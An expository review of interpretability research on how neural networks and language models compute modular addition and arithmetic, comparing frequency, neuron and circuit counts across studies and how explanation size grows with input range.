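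*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, reports that logarithmic curves fitted the counts in all three architectures with a very high R², a measure of fit that equals 1 when a curve passes through every point. The two kinds of transformer had nearly identical constants. If the count were exactly ln n, it would rise from 1.9 to 8.3 between n = 7 and n = 4,013. N grows about 330,000-fold over that range, so the two endpoints would give α = 0.11. This leaves open whether such a flat curve is a logarithm or a small power of N.

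These curves compare different networks that varied in more than n, because McCracken and colleagues adjusted the training settings for each n. In the MLPs, they reduced the weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, from 0.005 at the smallest n to 0.0000005 at the largest. The share of pairs used for training also varied. The transformers were trained on all 49 pairs at n = 7 but only 23% of the 16 million pairs at n = 4,013.

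Some of the flatness of the MLP curve may come from the networks' growing width. The MLPs had 8n neurons, so they grew from 24 neurons to about 40,000. In another experiment, McCracken and colleagues kept n at 91 and widened the layer from 128 neurons to more than 8,000, and the wider networks tended to use fewer frequencies. Training networks of one fixed width at every n would show how much the width contributes, at least until n became too large for that width.

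Networks with more layers also used fewer frequencies across almost all the training settings tested, yet they had lower error and larger leads for the correct answer. McCracken and colleagues suggest that later layers repeat the first layer's calculation, which adds to the lead each time. If so, a deeper network has fewer frequencies but uses each of them in more places, and a count of distinct frequencies does not include this repeated use.

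### Networks that use every frequency

The simplest architecture learns every available frequency instead of a logarithmic number of them. It has only one hidden layer (a layer of neurons between input and output) and takes its operands as one-hot inputs, which represent the number a as a list of n entries that are all 0 except for a 1 in position a. There are ⌊n/2⌋ available frequencies (n/2 rounded down), because a frequency above n/2 gives the same cosines as one below it.

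Andrey Gromov constructed such a solution in 2023, with each neuron devoted to one frequency. Depen Morwani and colleagues later proved that using all the frequencies gives the largest possible margin, which is the correct answer's lead relative to the size of the weights. That takes 56 frequencies at n = 113, where ln n would give 4.7, and 2,006 at n = 4,013, where ln n would give 8.3. The count grows in proportion to n, so α is 1/2.

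Work from 2026 confirms the pattern. The network that He and colleagues trained at n = 23 used all 11 frequencies. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with 256 neurons at n = 97 and found the neurons spread roughly evenly over all 48 frequencies.

A theorem in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the spread. It covers networks with one-hot inputs, one hidden layer and squaring neurons, trained on every pair. Each neuron's random starting weights contain a mixture of all the frequencies. Training almost always leaves the neuron with the one that had the best starting position, which is equally likely to be any of them. If 256 neurons each end up with one of 48 frequencies at random, the expected number of missing frequencies is less than one. In this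 architecture, then, the number of frequencies grows with n because many neurons settle on a frequency separately, and more frequencies are available when n is larger.

McCracken and colleagues found how to switch between the two kinds of growth. They trained MLPs with 1,024 neurons per layer for every n from 59 to 66. With one-hot inputs and one hidden layer, the networks learned about n/2 frequencies. Adding a second hidden layer or a trainable embedding reduced this to a few. The trainable embedding explains why Neel Nanda and colleagues, who first worked out how a transformer does modular addition, had found only three to eight frequencies in networks with one hidden layer.

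McCracken and colleagues do not know why the switch happens. Their theorem makes it more puzzling, because it too implies that using all the frequencies gives the largest lead. One possible clue is that the neurons' frequencies no longer look independent once the neurons all read from the same embedding or feed into a shared second layer. This fits both triggers, but it doesn't explain why the networks end up with roughly ln n frequencies.

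### Neurons behind each frequency

A frequency is a large unit, because implementing one may take many neurons. McCracken and colleagues' theorem doesn't specify how many. In one of their networks at n = 91, one frequency had a group of 14 neurons, and another group had only four. They also describe an exact solution that uses about log n frequencies but needs a neuron for each remainder, so its neuron count grows in proportion to n.

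The number of neurons needed varies widely among hand-built networks. Swaroop constructed networks for n = 97 by spreading frequencies evenly over the neurons and choosing phases at random. With cosine weights and ReLU neurons, accuracy was 37% with 64 neurons, 75% with 128 and 98% with 256. Squaring neurons reached 96% with 64. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a similar ReLU construction approaches perfect accuracy as neurons are added. Google's PAIR research group demonstrated modular addition at n = 67 with five neurons, after building the circle into the embedding.

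Counting dimensions instead of neurons gives a much steadier total. *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) proves that the inputs to all the neurons of one frequency vary in only two or four dimensions, however many neurons there are. Two dimensions are enough if each neuron has the same phase for both operands. In the paper's Clock and Pizza transformers at n = 59, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation. At two dimensions per frequency, a network with ln n frequencies would have about 2 ln n dimensions, even if it had thousands of neurons.

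The extra neurons still do some work, because the unwanted terms cancel only when there are enough different phases. But the training procedure has a large influence on how many take part. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, trained networks at n = 31 with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and one-hot inputs. They measured the effective number of neurons in the first layer as

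(a₁ + a₂ + …)² / (a₁² + a₂² + …)

where a₁ is the overall strength of the first neuron's outgoing weights. If 154 neurons had equal strengths and the rest had none, the formula would give 154, which is also the average they found after ordinary training.

During training, every neuron receives a signal that determines how its incoming weights change, and some neurons receive much stronger signals than others. Sager and colleagues next changed only the strength of these signals, rescaling them so that all were equally strong. The effective number rose to 254 out of 256, and no neurons were left nearly unused, compared with about 84 under ordinary training. The networks still added angles on circles, but test accuracy fell slightly, from 99.8% to 97.6%.

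In layers of 2,048 neurons, the effective number was 332 under ordinary training and 2,046 under the modified procedure. An eightfold increase in width thus roughly doubled the neurons in use under ordinary training and multiplied them by eight under the modified procedure. If networks widen with n, as McCracken and colleagues' MLPs did, a growth curve measured in neurons could therefore be steep or shallow depending on the training procedure, even with the same algorithm in every network.

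### The table inside the embedding

The frequency count also omits the table that maps each number to points on the circles. A network has no general procedure for computing cos(2πfa/n), so it stores the result for each a in the embedding, which has n rows, just as the model in bag (c) had to store the remainders of every operand. Each frequency needs a cosine and a sine in every row, so five frequencies at n = 113 take 1,130 stored values, and eight frequencies at n = 4,013 take about 64,000. Between these two points α is 0.57, slightly above the 1/2 that comes from the n rows alone. The embedding is still far smaller than the full addition table, which has 16 million entries at n = 4,013.

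If the explanation can take the cosine formula for granted, these rows need no separate entries. Swaroop tested this kind of shortening on one-hot networks at n = 97, where each neuron has 291 weights: 97 for each of the two operands and 97 for the answers. The operand weights look more like square waves, which jump between two values, than smooth cosines. Swaroop reduced each neuron to one frequency and three phases, then rebuilt all 291 weights from those four numbers. The rebuilt networks were right on 99.9% of unseen pairs, almost the same as the originals.

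Swaroop applied the same procedure to networks trained with 30% of the training answers deliberately wrong. These networks were right on only 0.4% of unseen pairs, but the rebuilt versions were right on 95.8%. The weights contained the general algorithm, though it did not control the output. A short description can therefore be correct about the task but unfaithful to the network, so its accuracy alone is a poor measure of how well it explains the network.

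### Growth through repetition

A one-hot network at n = 113 repeats one calculation with 56 different values of f. The instruction "for every f from 1 to ⌊n/2⌋, add cos(2πf(a + b − c)/n)" describes it completely and is equally short for every n. But the number of frequencies in the explanation grows as the square root of N. Bag (b) has the same exponent, but each of its strips handles a different range of results. A researcher who saw only the exponent could therefore mistake the network's repetition for a collection of special cases.

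Removing parts of a network would show whether it works by strips or by frequencies. If it worked by strips, removing one would damage only the sums whose results lie in that strip. With all 56 frequencies, the correct answer scores 56 and every other answer scores −0.5, a lead of 56.5. Removing any one frequency still leaves a lead of at least 54.5 on every input, so no answer changes. Rangamani (2025), in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, found that recurrent networks, which read their inputs one at a time, also use a small set of frequencies for modular addition and tolerate the loss of individual ones.

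The same networks can therefore produce two different growth curves. A list of every frequency present grows as n/2. Explanation size, S, includes only the parts needed for a fixed level of faithfulness, and most of the 56 frequencies may be unnecessary. McCracken and colleagues' formula implies that nine frequencies drawn at random would keep the correct answer clearly ahead with 99% probability, provided the neurons within each frequency still cancel their unwanted terms. S would then grow roughly as the logarithm of n, even in networks that contain every frequency.

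He and colleagues compared networks with the same number of neurons at n = 23, and the correct answer had the largest lead when the neurons were spread over all the frequencies. So the one-hot networks aren't necessarily wasting their neurons. Counting frequencies would make the better network look more complicated, even though it has no more neurons than the others.

In modular multiplication, the growth can come entirely from the choice of unit. Earlier researchers looked for waves over the numbers in their usual order and reported that transformers trained on this task need all the frequencies. But multiplication becomes addition of exponents if the numbers are written as powers of a suitable base. For n = 7 and base 3, 3² and 3³ leave remainders 2 and 6. Adding the exponents gives 3⁵, which leaves remainder 5, the same as 2 × 6 = 12. In *The Discrete Log Clock*, Nguyen ordered the numbers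 by exponent for n = 113 and found that the transformer's embedding used only a small set of frequencies.

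## Heuristic neurons in language-model arithmetic

Unlike the modular-addition networks, which learned a single task, a language model learns arithmetic while learning to predict ordinary text. Nikankin and colleagues counted the neurons that Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, uses for arithmetic. They repeated their main experiments on Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J and got similar results. None of the four models had extra training in arithmetic.

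### Finding the neurons

Each prompt consists of two numbers joined by an operator and followed by an equals sign, as in "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B reads every number up to 1,000 as a single token, so it has to produce the whole answer in one step. The operators were addition, subtraction, multiplication and whole-number division, and the researchers limited the operands to 0 to 300 for efficiency. To find the circuit, they used 100 prompts per operator that the model answers correctly.

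They located the important components by swapping activations. They ran the model on "226 − 68 =" but overwrote one component's activity with its activity on another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the component matters, the model becomes less confident in 158 and more confident in 38. The size of the effect is

E = ½ · [(P\*(38) − P(38)) / P(38) + (P(158) − P\*(158)) / P\*(158)]

where P is a probability before the swap and P\* the probability after it. Suppose the probability of 38 rises from 0.01 to 0.02 and that of 158 falls from 0.9 to 0.6. The two fractions are then 1 and 0.5, and E is 0.75.

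Very few attention heads (the separate units within an attention stage) had a large effect. Three matter for every operator, and each copies one token, either an operand or the operator, to the position of the equals sign. The MLPs in the second half of the network then produce the answer there. A simple classifier trained to read the answer from the model's activity succeeded only at that position, and only from layer 16 of 32 onwards. The circuit of heads and MLPs was 96% faithful on average. Addition, subtraction and division needed six heads each, while multiplication needed 20 to reach 90% faithfulness. Multiplication has by far the fewest usable problems, so the number of heads does not simply grow with the number of inputs.

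Nikankin and colleagues then ranked single neurons in the last 16 layers with the same swapping procedure. Keeping the 200 highest-ranked neurons in each layer, about 1.5% of the total, was enough for high faithfulness, which comes to 3,200 neurons per operator.

This total leaves out the first layer's MLP, where the circuit needs another 1% or so of the neurons. These neurons respond to properties of a single number, such as being close to 17 or 170, being above 100, or ending in 8. The frequency count for the modular-addition networks also left out the embedding, which does a similar job.

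### Matching neurons to rules

For each neuron, the researchers drew a map of its activation over all pairs of operands. Many maps show a clear pattern, such as a diagonal band or evenly spaced stripes. From these patterns, they drew up five types of rule:

| Rule type | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Range | An operand or the result lies in an interval | Sums from 240 to 270; the neuron most favours 254, 255 and 253 |
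| Remainder | An operand or the result leaves a certain remainder | Differences divisible by 8; the neuron most favours 192, 384 and 288 |
| Digit pattern | Certain digits of an operand or the result are fixed | Sums with 6 as the tens digit; the neuron most favours 164, 163 and 464 |
| Identical operands | Both operands are equal | In subtraction, the neuron favours 0 |
| Multi-result | The neuron favours two to four unrelated answers | In division only, for instance 4, 5 and 7 |

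Some neurons respond to a single operand, and the numbers that activate them most strongly look unrelated to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues think these neurons often prepare information for later layers.

A program then compared every neuron with every rule. For example, about 4,200 subtraction prompts satisfy the rule "the result lies between 150 and 180". To test a neuron against this rule, the program multiplied the neuron's activation on each prompt by how strongly the neuron's output favours the correct answer, then picked the 4,200 prompts with the highest products. If at least 60% of those prompts satisfied the rule, the neuron counted as a match. 91% of the neurons matched at least one rule.

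The researchers set the 60% threshold by estimating false matches and missed matches by hand. This threshold is stricter for narrow rules than for broad ones. For example, half of all addition prompts have an even first operand, so a neuron whose activation didn't depend on parity would still overlap by about 50% with the rule "the first operand is even".

Arora and colleagues found the same kinds of neurons in a related model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using another tracing method and operands up to 99. For each last digit of the sum, at least one neuron's influence on the answer reliably separated sums ending in that digit from the rest. They found almost no such neurons for remainders after division by numbers other than 2, 5 and 10. Nikankin and colleagues' rules include remainders for 7, 11 and 13, so some of their matches between neurons and rules may be loose, or may belong to operators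 other than addition.

### Removing the rules

A match shows what a neuron responds to, but not whether the model uses it. Nikankin and colleagues therefore took one rule at a time and set all the neurons matching it to zero. On prompts that satisfy the rule, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%. It fell less on other prompts. According to the researchers, most answers were still correct because some neurons respond to only some of the prompts their rule covers, and because several rules support each answer.

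For each prompt, the researchers also removed neurons whose rules the prompt satisfies. For 226 − 68, these included neurons for an even first operand and neurons for results between 150 and 180. This reduced accuracy much more than removing the same number of neurons whose rules the prompt does not satisfy. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage they examined.

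Llama3-8B answers 97% of the additions correctly, 96% of the subtractions, 92% of the divisions and 84% of the multiplications. To test whether the model fails where it has too few heuristics, the researchers compared 50 prompts that it answers correctly with 50 that it gets wrong. The wrongly answered prompts had more matching neurons on average, but together those neurons supported the correct answer slightly less. Errors at a wider range would therefore not prove that the model had too few heuristics.

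### Neither algorithm nor memorisation

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", a combination of many memorised rules. They place this between using a robust algorithm and memorising answers. They think a separate algorithm is unlikely because removing the rules destroys accuracy throughout training.

The removal experiments are good evidence that these neurons produce the answers, but weaker evidence that the rules are unrelated to one another. A network that used an algorithm could also have neurons that respond to remainders or ranges. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) suggest that many of the neurons are fragments of circuits that each handle one digit of the answer.

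Nikankin and colleagues name two limits of their study. People chose the rule types based on patterns they recognise, so the 9% of neurons without a match may fit rules that nobody has thought to look for. The models also process several digits as one token, whereas the written methods people learn need separate digits, so a model that processes single digits might work differently. Baeumel and colleagues tested one such model, Gemma 2 9B, on three-digit sums. While it produced the first digit of the answer, they found many neurons sensitive to the hundreds digits and none sensitive to the units. For a model like this, a wider range of inputs requires more steps, but the number of possible answers at each step stays the same.

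### One point on a growth curve

Operands from 0 to 300 give 301² = 90,601 pairs, or about 28 for each of the 3,200 neurons. For addition, all these pairs are usable. The other operators lose those whose answer is negative, undefined or too large for one token:

| Operator | Usable pairs | Pairs per neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 90,601 | 28 |
| Division | 90,300 | 28 |
| Subtraction | 45,451 | 14 |
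| Multiplication | about 5,800 | 1.8 |

The multiplication circuit has only 1.8 pairs per neuron, so it is nearly as large as a lookup table. But the researchers kept 200 neurons per layer for every operator, so the differences in the last column come only from the number of pairs. If each circuit were instead sized to reach the same level of faithfulness, the explanation size S might be well below 3,200 for some operators.

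The study did not vary the range, so it provides one point, which fits any growth law. Subtraction would be the best operator for a second measurement, because all its non-negative results still fit in one token when the operands go up to 1,000. The number of usable pairs would rise elevenfold, to 501,501. Starting from 3,200 neurons, the growth laws predict:

| Growth law | Neurons for operands up to 1,000 |
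|---|---|
| Lookup table, or rules that each cover a fixed number of pairs (α = 1) | 35,300 |
| Ranges of results with a fixed width (α = 1/2) | 10,600 |
| Ranges that widen with n (α = 1/4) | 5,800 |
| Proportional to log N | 3,900 |
| Constant (α = 0) | 3,200 |

The 16 layers have about 229,000 MLP neurons, enough for any of these numbers. Counting neurons could easily distinguish 10,600 from 3,200, but distinguishing 3,900 from 3,200 would require faithfulness to stay very steady. For addition, half the pairs at this range have sums above 1,000, and leaving them out lowers the lookup-table prediction to 17,700.

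The mix of rules suggests a value in between, because a wider range requires more range rules but not more last-digit rules. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) applied the same matching procedure to 784 addition neurons in Llama3-8B. For ordinary sums, about 27% of the labels they assigned were for range rules. If the number of neurons with range rules grew in proportion to n and the number of other neurons stayed the same, 3,200 neurons would become about 5,200, which gives an exponent of 0.2. This is a rough guess, since one neuron can have several labels, and the number of rules about the hundreds digit would probably grow too.

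No published study appears to have repeated the neuron count at several ranges. Feucht and colleagues saw errors on larger numbers, which may mean that wider ranges need more neurons, but those errors also come from a single range.

Counts from different studies can't fill the gap. Naganna and colleagues used problems with answers up to 999, whereas Nikankin and colleagues' sums stop at 600, but both groups chose to keep 200 neurons per layer, so the equal counts aren't evidence about growth. Baeumel and colleagues studied the same model with three-digit operands. They selected neurons whose activation differs between digit sums at one position, such as 7 + 1 and 4 + 3 in the units. On average, 60.3% of the neurons in a layer belonged to one of the digit circuits. The selection method explains the jump from 1.5%, since a neuron's activation can vary with a digit without having much effect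 on the answer. Treating the jump as growth would mean a 40-fold increase in neurons while the number of pairs grows at most elevenfold, which would give an exponent well above that of a lookup table.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) comes closest to varying the input range. Sun divided addition into 64 subtasks, one for each combination of operand lengths from one to eight digits. For each subtask, Sun ranked the roughly 79,000 connections between components in Gemma-2-2b by importance, then compared the rankings across subtasks. Grouping subtasks whose rankings have a correlation of at least 0.6 gives about five families, such as operands of equal length or a longer first operand. Swapping the operands can change accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

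Sun argues that a model with a different algorithm for every length must fail at some length, because its capacity is finite. The count of five families for 64 subtasks is less encouraging than it seems, because it depends on the correlation threshold. A threshold of 0.4 gives one family, and a threshold close to 1 gives 64. Sun also fixed every circuit at the 200 most important components, so their sizes cannot show whether longer operands need more components.

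An earlier version of this work, *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* by Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), reports substantially different circuits for four-digit and eight-digit addition. It covers only attention heads, on the assumption that MLPs mainly retrieve facts. In the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, the heads mostly fetch the operands and the MLPs produce the answer. If Gemma-2-2b works similarly, the reported circuits may differ only in how they fetch digits from short and long numbers.

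### Adding a second operator

Another way to widen the domain is to add an operator. Nikankin and colleagues compared the neuron sets for the four operators and found an average overlap of 54% between any two, measured as intersection over union. If two sets of 3,200 share x neurons, then

x / (6,400 − x) = 0.54

which gives x ≈ 2,240. Together, the two operators use about 4,160 neurons, so the second one adds only 960. The researchers call the overlap relatively low and describe roughly 45% of each operator's neurons as unique, but 54% of the union amounts to 70% of either set. Two random selections of 200 neurons per layer would share only about 45 neurons in total.

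Addition and division have about 90,000 pairs each. At the average overlap, covering both operators instead of one doubles N and raises the number of neurons by 30%, which gives an exponent of 0.38. By the same reasoning, all four operators need between 4,160 and about 6,100 neurons, compared with 12,800 if they shared none.

This exponent probably does not carry over to wider ranges. A new operator uses the same numbers as the old one, so a neuron that responds to even first operands can be useful for both operators. Operands above 300 would need new range rules even for the same operator.

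The overlap also depends on how researchers select the neurons. Baeumel and colleagues compared the 100 highest-ranked neurons for each digit position and found that addition and subtraction shared only 9% to 20% of them. With so little overlap, adding a second operator would nearly double the number of neurons.

### Writing the same problem differently

The range of inputs can also grow to include new ways of writing the same calculation. Naganna and colleagues compared ordinary sums, word problems and Python code in three Llama models. For each format, they selected the 200 most important neurons per layer, using only problems that the model answered correctly. In Llama3-8B, the selections for all three formats shared between 733 and 803 neurons, depending on the operator.

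Naganna and colleagues ran the model with only these shared neurons active in the later MLPs. They varied how many neurons per layer they selected for each format before looking for shared ones. When they selected 100 to 500 per layer, faithfulness on addition and subtraction came close to that of the full model. At 200 per layer, the shared set for addition has 784 neurons, so 3,200 may be several times more than addition needs.

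The shared neurons also tend to follow similar rules in each format. For addition, 54% of those with a match had exactly the same rule types in all three formats, compared with about 5% when the researchers shuffled the labels. For the other operators, the figure was between 20% and 25%.

Next, the researchers took problems that the model solves in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97% of the errors, while copying the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats share one circuit, and that failures come mostly from the state of that circuit. However, they copied activations in the layers from 16 onward, and a simple classifier can read the answer from the model's activity in most of those layers.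 The copied activations therefore contained an answer the model had already computed. The experiment shows that the shared neurons can deliver an answer in any of the formats, but not that they can calculate it in all of them.

None of these formats spells out the numbers. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same additions and subtractions in digits and in number words, such as "forty-four plus twenty-two equals". For each format, they selected the most important 1% of MLP units. The overlap with the units for digits (again intersection over union) was 0.145 for English, 0.078 for Spanish and 0.069 for Italian. Adding English number words to digits doubles the number of problems and, at an overlap of 0.145, increases the number of units by 75%, which gives an exponent of 0.8.

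These results are closer to Naganna and colleagues' than they seem. If three sets of 3,200 neurons have 784 in common, their union contains between 4,400 and 8,000 neurons, so the overlap as a fraction of the union is between 0.10 and 0.18. However, sharing among three formats is a stricter requirement than sharing between two.

The low overlap for number words may partly reflect failed calculations, because De Varda and colleagues located the units from the model's answer whether or not it was correct. The median model solved 87% of the problems in digits, but 36% in English words, 18% in Spanish and 7% in Italian. Models with more overlap were more accurate in English, and models almost never solved a problem in words unless it engaged the units for digits. The unit counts behind an exponent of 0.8 therefore include units that do not help the model reach correct answers.

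Counting larger parts makes the formats look more alike. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) compared circuits made of connections between whole attention heads and MLPs in five models. It found similar circuits for digits and number words, but different ones when the model had to spell out an expression instead of calculating it. Both findings can be true if number words use the same connections between components as digits but activate different neurons inside them. Adding number words would then increase the count of connections much less than the count of neurons.

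## Periodic and digit-by-digit mechanisms reused across ranges and tasks

Several groups studied the same or closely related models and found a mechanism closer to an algorithm than to a bag of heuristics. They report that a language model represents a number as a combination of waves, as the modular-addition networks do, and adds two numbers by adding angles. A few waves can cover a wide range of numbers, so this mechanism should grow much more slowly with the range than a collection of range rules would.

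### Numbers as waves

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, described waves over the possible answers in GPT-2-XL, a language model that they trained further on sums of numbers up to 260. When the model adds 15 and 93, some layers raise the scores of all numbers near 108. Others raise the scores of all numbers that have the same remainder as 108 when divided by a small number such as 2. A wave with a period of several hundred has one broad peak, which gives the rough size of the answer, and waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10 select among the numbers under that peak. The five strongest waves together were enough to give 108 the highest score.

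This would be hard with the long wave alone, because GPT-2-XL has single tokens for numbers up to 520 and the model would have to place the wave's peak exactly on one of them. Once a wave of period 10 has fixed the last digit, the nearest alternatives to 108 are 98 and 118, so the long wave's peak can be off by almost 5 without changing the answer.

The short waves come from ordinary text, not from training on sums. When Zhou and colleagues started the same network from random weights and trained it on the sums, it learned only long waves and was less accurate. Giving it the token embeddings of a pretrained model raised its test accuracy to 100%.

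Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found periodic representations of numbers in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B without any extra training. They described each number from 0 to 99 with nine quantities, namely its size and a cosine and a sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. At some layers of GPT-J, nine such quantities computed from the sum a + b captured the information behind the answer better than 27 quantities from a standard compression method. The same description did worse than compression to nine quantities on whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation. GPT-J's representation changed abruptly at 100, so a mechanism found with two-digit numbers may not carry over to three-digit numbers.

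### One adder for numbers, months, weekdays and hours

Feucht and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B computes which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in ordinary arithmetic, and converts 14 to February in later layers. Earlier researchers had found that the model arranges the months, which repeat every 12, on a circle, but it does not get the answer by moving six steps around that circle.

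The main evidence comes from copying activity between prompts. The researchers first searched for a few directions in the model's activity along which copying would transfer a particular quantity from one prompt to another. Just before the MLP of layer 18, they could separately transfer the starting month and the number of months to add. Just after it, these transfers mostly failed, but they could now transfer the result. Much of the combining of the two inputs therefore happens in this MLP. The researchers found the same pattern for weekdays, hours and plain addition.

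The researchers then copied results from one task to another. If months questions use ordinary addition, copying the result of "6 + 8 =" into any months question should make the model answer February. Copying produced the predicted answer at least 40% of the time for all three calendar tasks. For months, it worked about as often as the model answers correctly without interference.

Copying activity in the opposite direction, from "six months after August" into a plain sum, should make the model answer 14. In more than 60% of cases, the model gave the predicted number or one exactly 100 higher, such as 114, and it never named a month. It also gave different numbers for totals that mean the same month, such as 3 and 15 for March, so the copied activity must have contained more than the name of the month.

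The model's mistakes also fit this account. It answered every months question correctly when the total was 12 or less, but only 55% of them when the total exceeded 12. If the model were moving around a circle, both kinds of question would be equally easy. Even when it answered wrongly, as with twenty months after October, copying the result into a plain sum often revealed the correct total (10 + 20 = 30 in this case). Many errors therefore arise when the model converts the total to a month.

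To find the neurons that compute the total, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's output points along the directions that carry the result:

ω = ‖Rd‖ / ‖d‖

Here d is the vector that the neuron adds to the model's activity, scaled by its activation, and R picks out the part of d that lies along the result directions. For addition, 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the layer, passed a cut-off of 0.4 chosen by eye.

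The 28 neurons form clusters with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron's activation rises and falls with the total at its cluster's period, and its output points along directions with the same period. For "four hours after 18:00", the total is 22. Each neuron in the period-5 cluster contributes a vector in its own direction within a plane, and the sum of these vectors points at roughly the angle for remainder 2. The clusters for periods 10 and 20 also give remainder 2, and the two neurons with period 2 indicate an even number. When the researchers switched off only these two neurons, some of the probability moved from the correct answer to its neighbours.

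Neurons in this model are well suited to adding angles because that requires multiplying waves, and each neuron multiplies two signals. In the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons take one signal mainly from the starting hour and the other mainly from the number of hours to add. In plain addition, both signals respond to both operands.

The researchers also tested how much of the layer's work these neurons do. They either set all other neurons in the layer 18 MLP to zero or set only the 28 to zero, and left the other layers alone. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent:

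| Task | Unmodified model | Only the 28 kept in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays, 1 to 7 days ahead | 92 | 90 | 41 |
| Weekdays, 8 to 14 days ahead | 68 | 58 | 29 |
| Months, 1 to 12 ahead | 81 | 78 | 37 |
| Months, 13 to 24 ahead | 65 | 71 | 24 |
| Hours, 1 to 24 ahead | 93 | 81 | 51 |
| Hours, 24 to 48 ahead | 69 | 52 | 30 |
| Addition, operands up to 100 | 95 | 86 | 24 |

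Reversing the sign of the 28 activations lowered accuracy on addition more than setting them to zero did, bringing it down to 3%. This fits the wave account, since flipping a wave's sign turns its peaks into troughs.

With only the 28 neurons kept in layer 18, the model retains 98% of its accuracy on weekdays up to a week ahead, 91% on addition and 75% on hours more than a day ahead. Without these neurons, it still gets about a quarter of the additions right, so the other layers also contribute, and the 28 neurons explain only layer 18's part of the calculation.

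### How the count grows with the largest sum

The calendar tasks involve smaller totals than plain addition, so comparing them gives a rough growth curve within one network:

| Task | Inputs | Largest total | Neurons needed, of the 28 | Periods used to steer the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 98 | 21 | 15 | 2, 5, 10 |
| Months | 288 | 36 | 16 | 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
| Hours | 1,152 | 72 | 25 | 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 |
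| Addition | 10,000 | 200 | 28 | 2, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100 |

A neuron counts as needed for a task if it passes that task's cut-off. For hours, one neuron outside the 28 also passes. The last column lists the periods that Feucht and colleagues adjusted to steer the model towards a chosen total. They selected periods whose directions overlap with those that carry the result, although for months the overlap is substantial only up to period 10.

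The neurons that the weekday and month tasks do not need all have long periods, and the two neurons with period 100 matter only for addition. To cover a wider range, the model thus seems to use additional neurons for the new scale while still using the old ones. This may also explain why copying activity from a months question into a plain sum can produce 114 instead of 14. Months questions never need a hundreds digit, so the copied activity may leave it undetermined.

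From weekdays to addition, the number of inputs grows from 98 to 10,000, which gives an exponent α of 0.13. The exponent is 0.28 when measured against the largest total instead. The neuron counts are also roughly proportional to the logarithm of the largest total, at 10 to 14 neurons per factor of ten. Logarithmic growth would make sense, because the periods 20, 50 and 100 are ten times 2, 5 and 10. If the pattern continued, each extra digit would add three periods, such as 200, 500 and 1,000.

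Four data points are too few to tell whether the number of neurons grows logarithmically or as a small power. For totals up to 999, the largest that fit in one token, extending the logarithmic fit in the addition count gives about 37 neurons, while extending the power-law fit in the largest total gives about 44. A slightly different cut-off could easily hide that difference.

The comparison is only suggestive, because the tasks differ in wording and in how well the model does them, as well as in range. The researchers also used 8 result directions for weekdays and months, but 16 for hours and addition. With more directions, a larger share of any neuron's output can fall along them, so more neurons pass the same cut-off. Part of the growth could therefore come from the method, and the largest jump in the table, from 16 neurons to 25, comes where the number of directions doubles. But the researchers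 tried more than 8 directions only for tasks where 8 had not transferred the quantities reliably enough, which suggests that larger ranges do need more directions.

Feucht and colleagues suspect from the errors on large sums that the cut-off missed neurons with long periods, so the count for addition is probably too low. Restricting plain addition to each of several ranges in turn, and keeping enough neurons to reach the same accuracy on each, would avoid most of these problems.

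The 28 neurons also do not convert totals to months, a step the researchers did not study. If the model stores a separate entry for each total, the explanation of this step would grow in proportion to the largest total. Accuracy on months falls from 100% for totals up to 12 to 68% for totals from 13 to 24 and 31% for totals from 25 to 36, which would fit a stored list that is less reliable for larger totals.

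It is easier to show that mechanisms are reused across tasks than that explanations grow with range. The three calendar tasks together add 1,538 inputs to the 10,000 sums, but only one neuron to the 28 in this layer.

### One circuit per digit

Baeumel and colleagues found another kind of compact structure in Llama3-8B, which seems to have separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits of the answer, even though it reads and writes three-digit numbers as single tokens.

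To test this, they copied the activity of one group from one sum to another. For example, 347 + 231 is 578 and 261 + 512 is 773. If the units group controls only the last digit, copying its activity from the second sum into the first should change 578 to 573. Across 200 pairs of sums, the model gave exactly the predicted number in 51% of cases for the units group, 33% for the tens group and 68.5% for the hundreds group. Changes to two or three digits at once were much less common. In Llama3-70B, the same test succeeded in only 15% to 34% of cases.

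These sums involved no carrying, so their digits were independent by design. Only about a third of all sums of two three-digit numbers with a three-digit result involve no carrying. In a separate experiment, Baeumel and colleagues copied the units group from 347 + 415 = 762, where 7 + 5 produces a carry, into 347 + 231 = 578. The probability of 572 rose much more than that of 582, the result with the carry, so the copy changed the last digit without transferring the carry. The model probably handles carries outside the units group.

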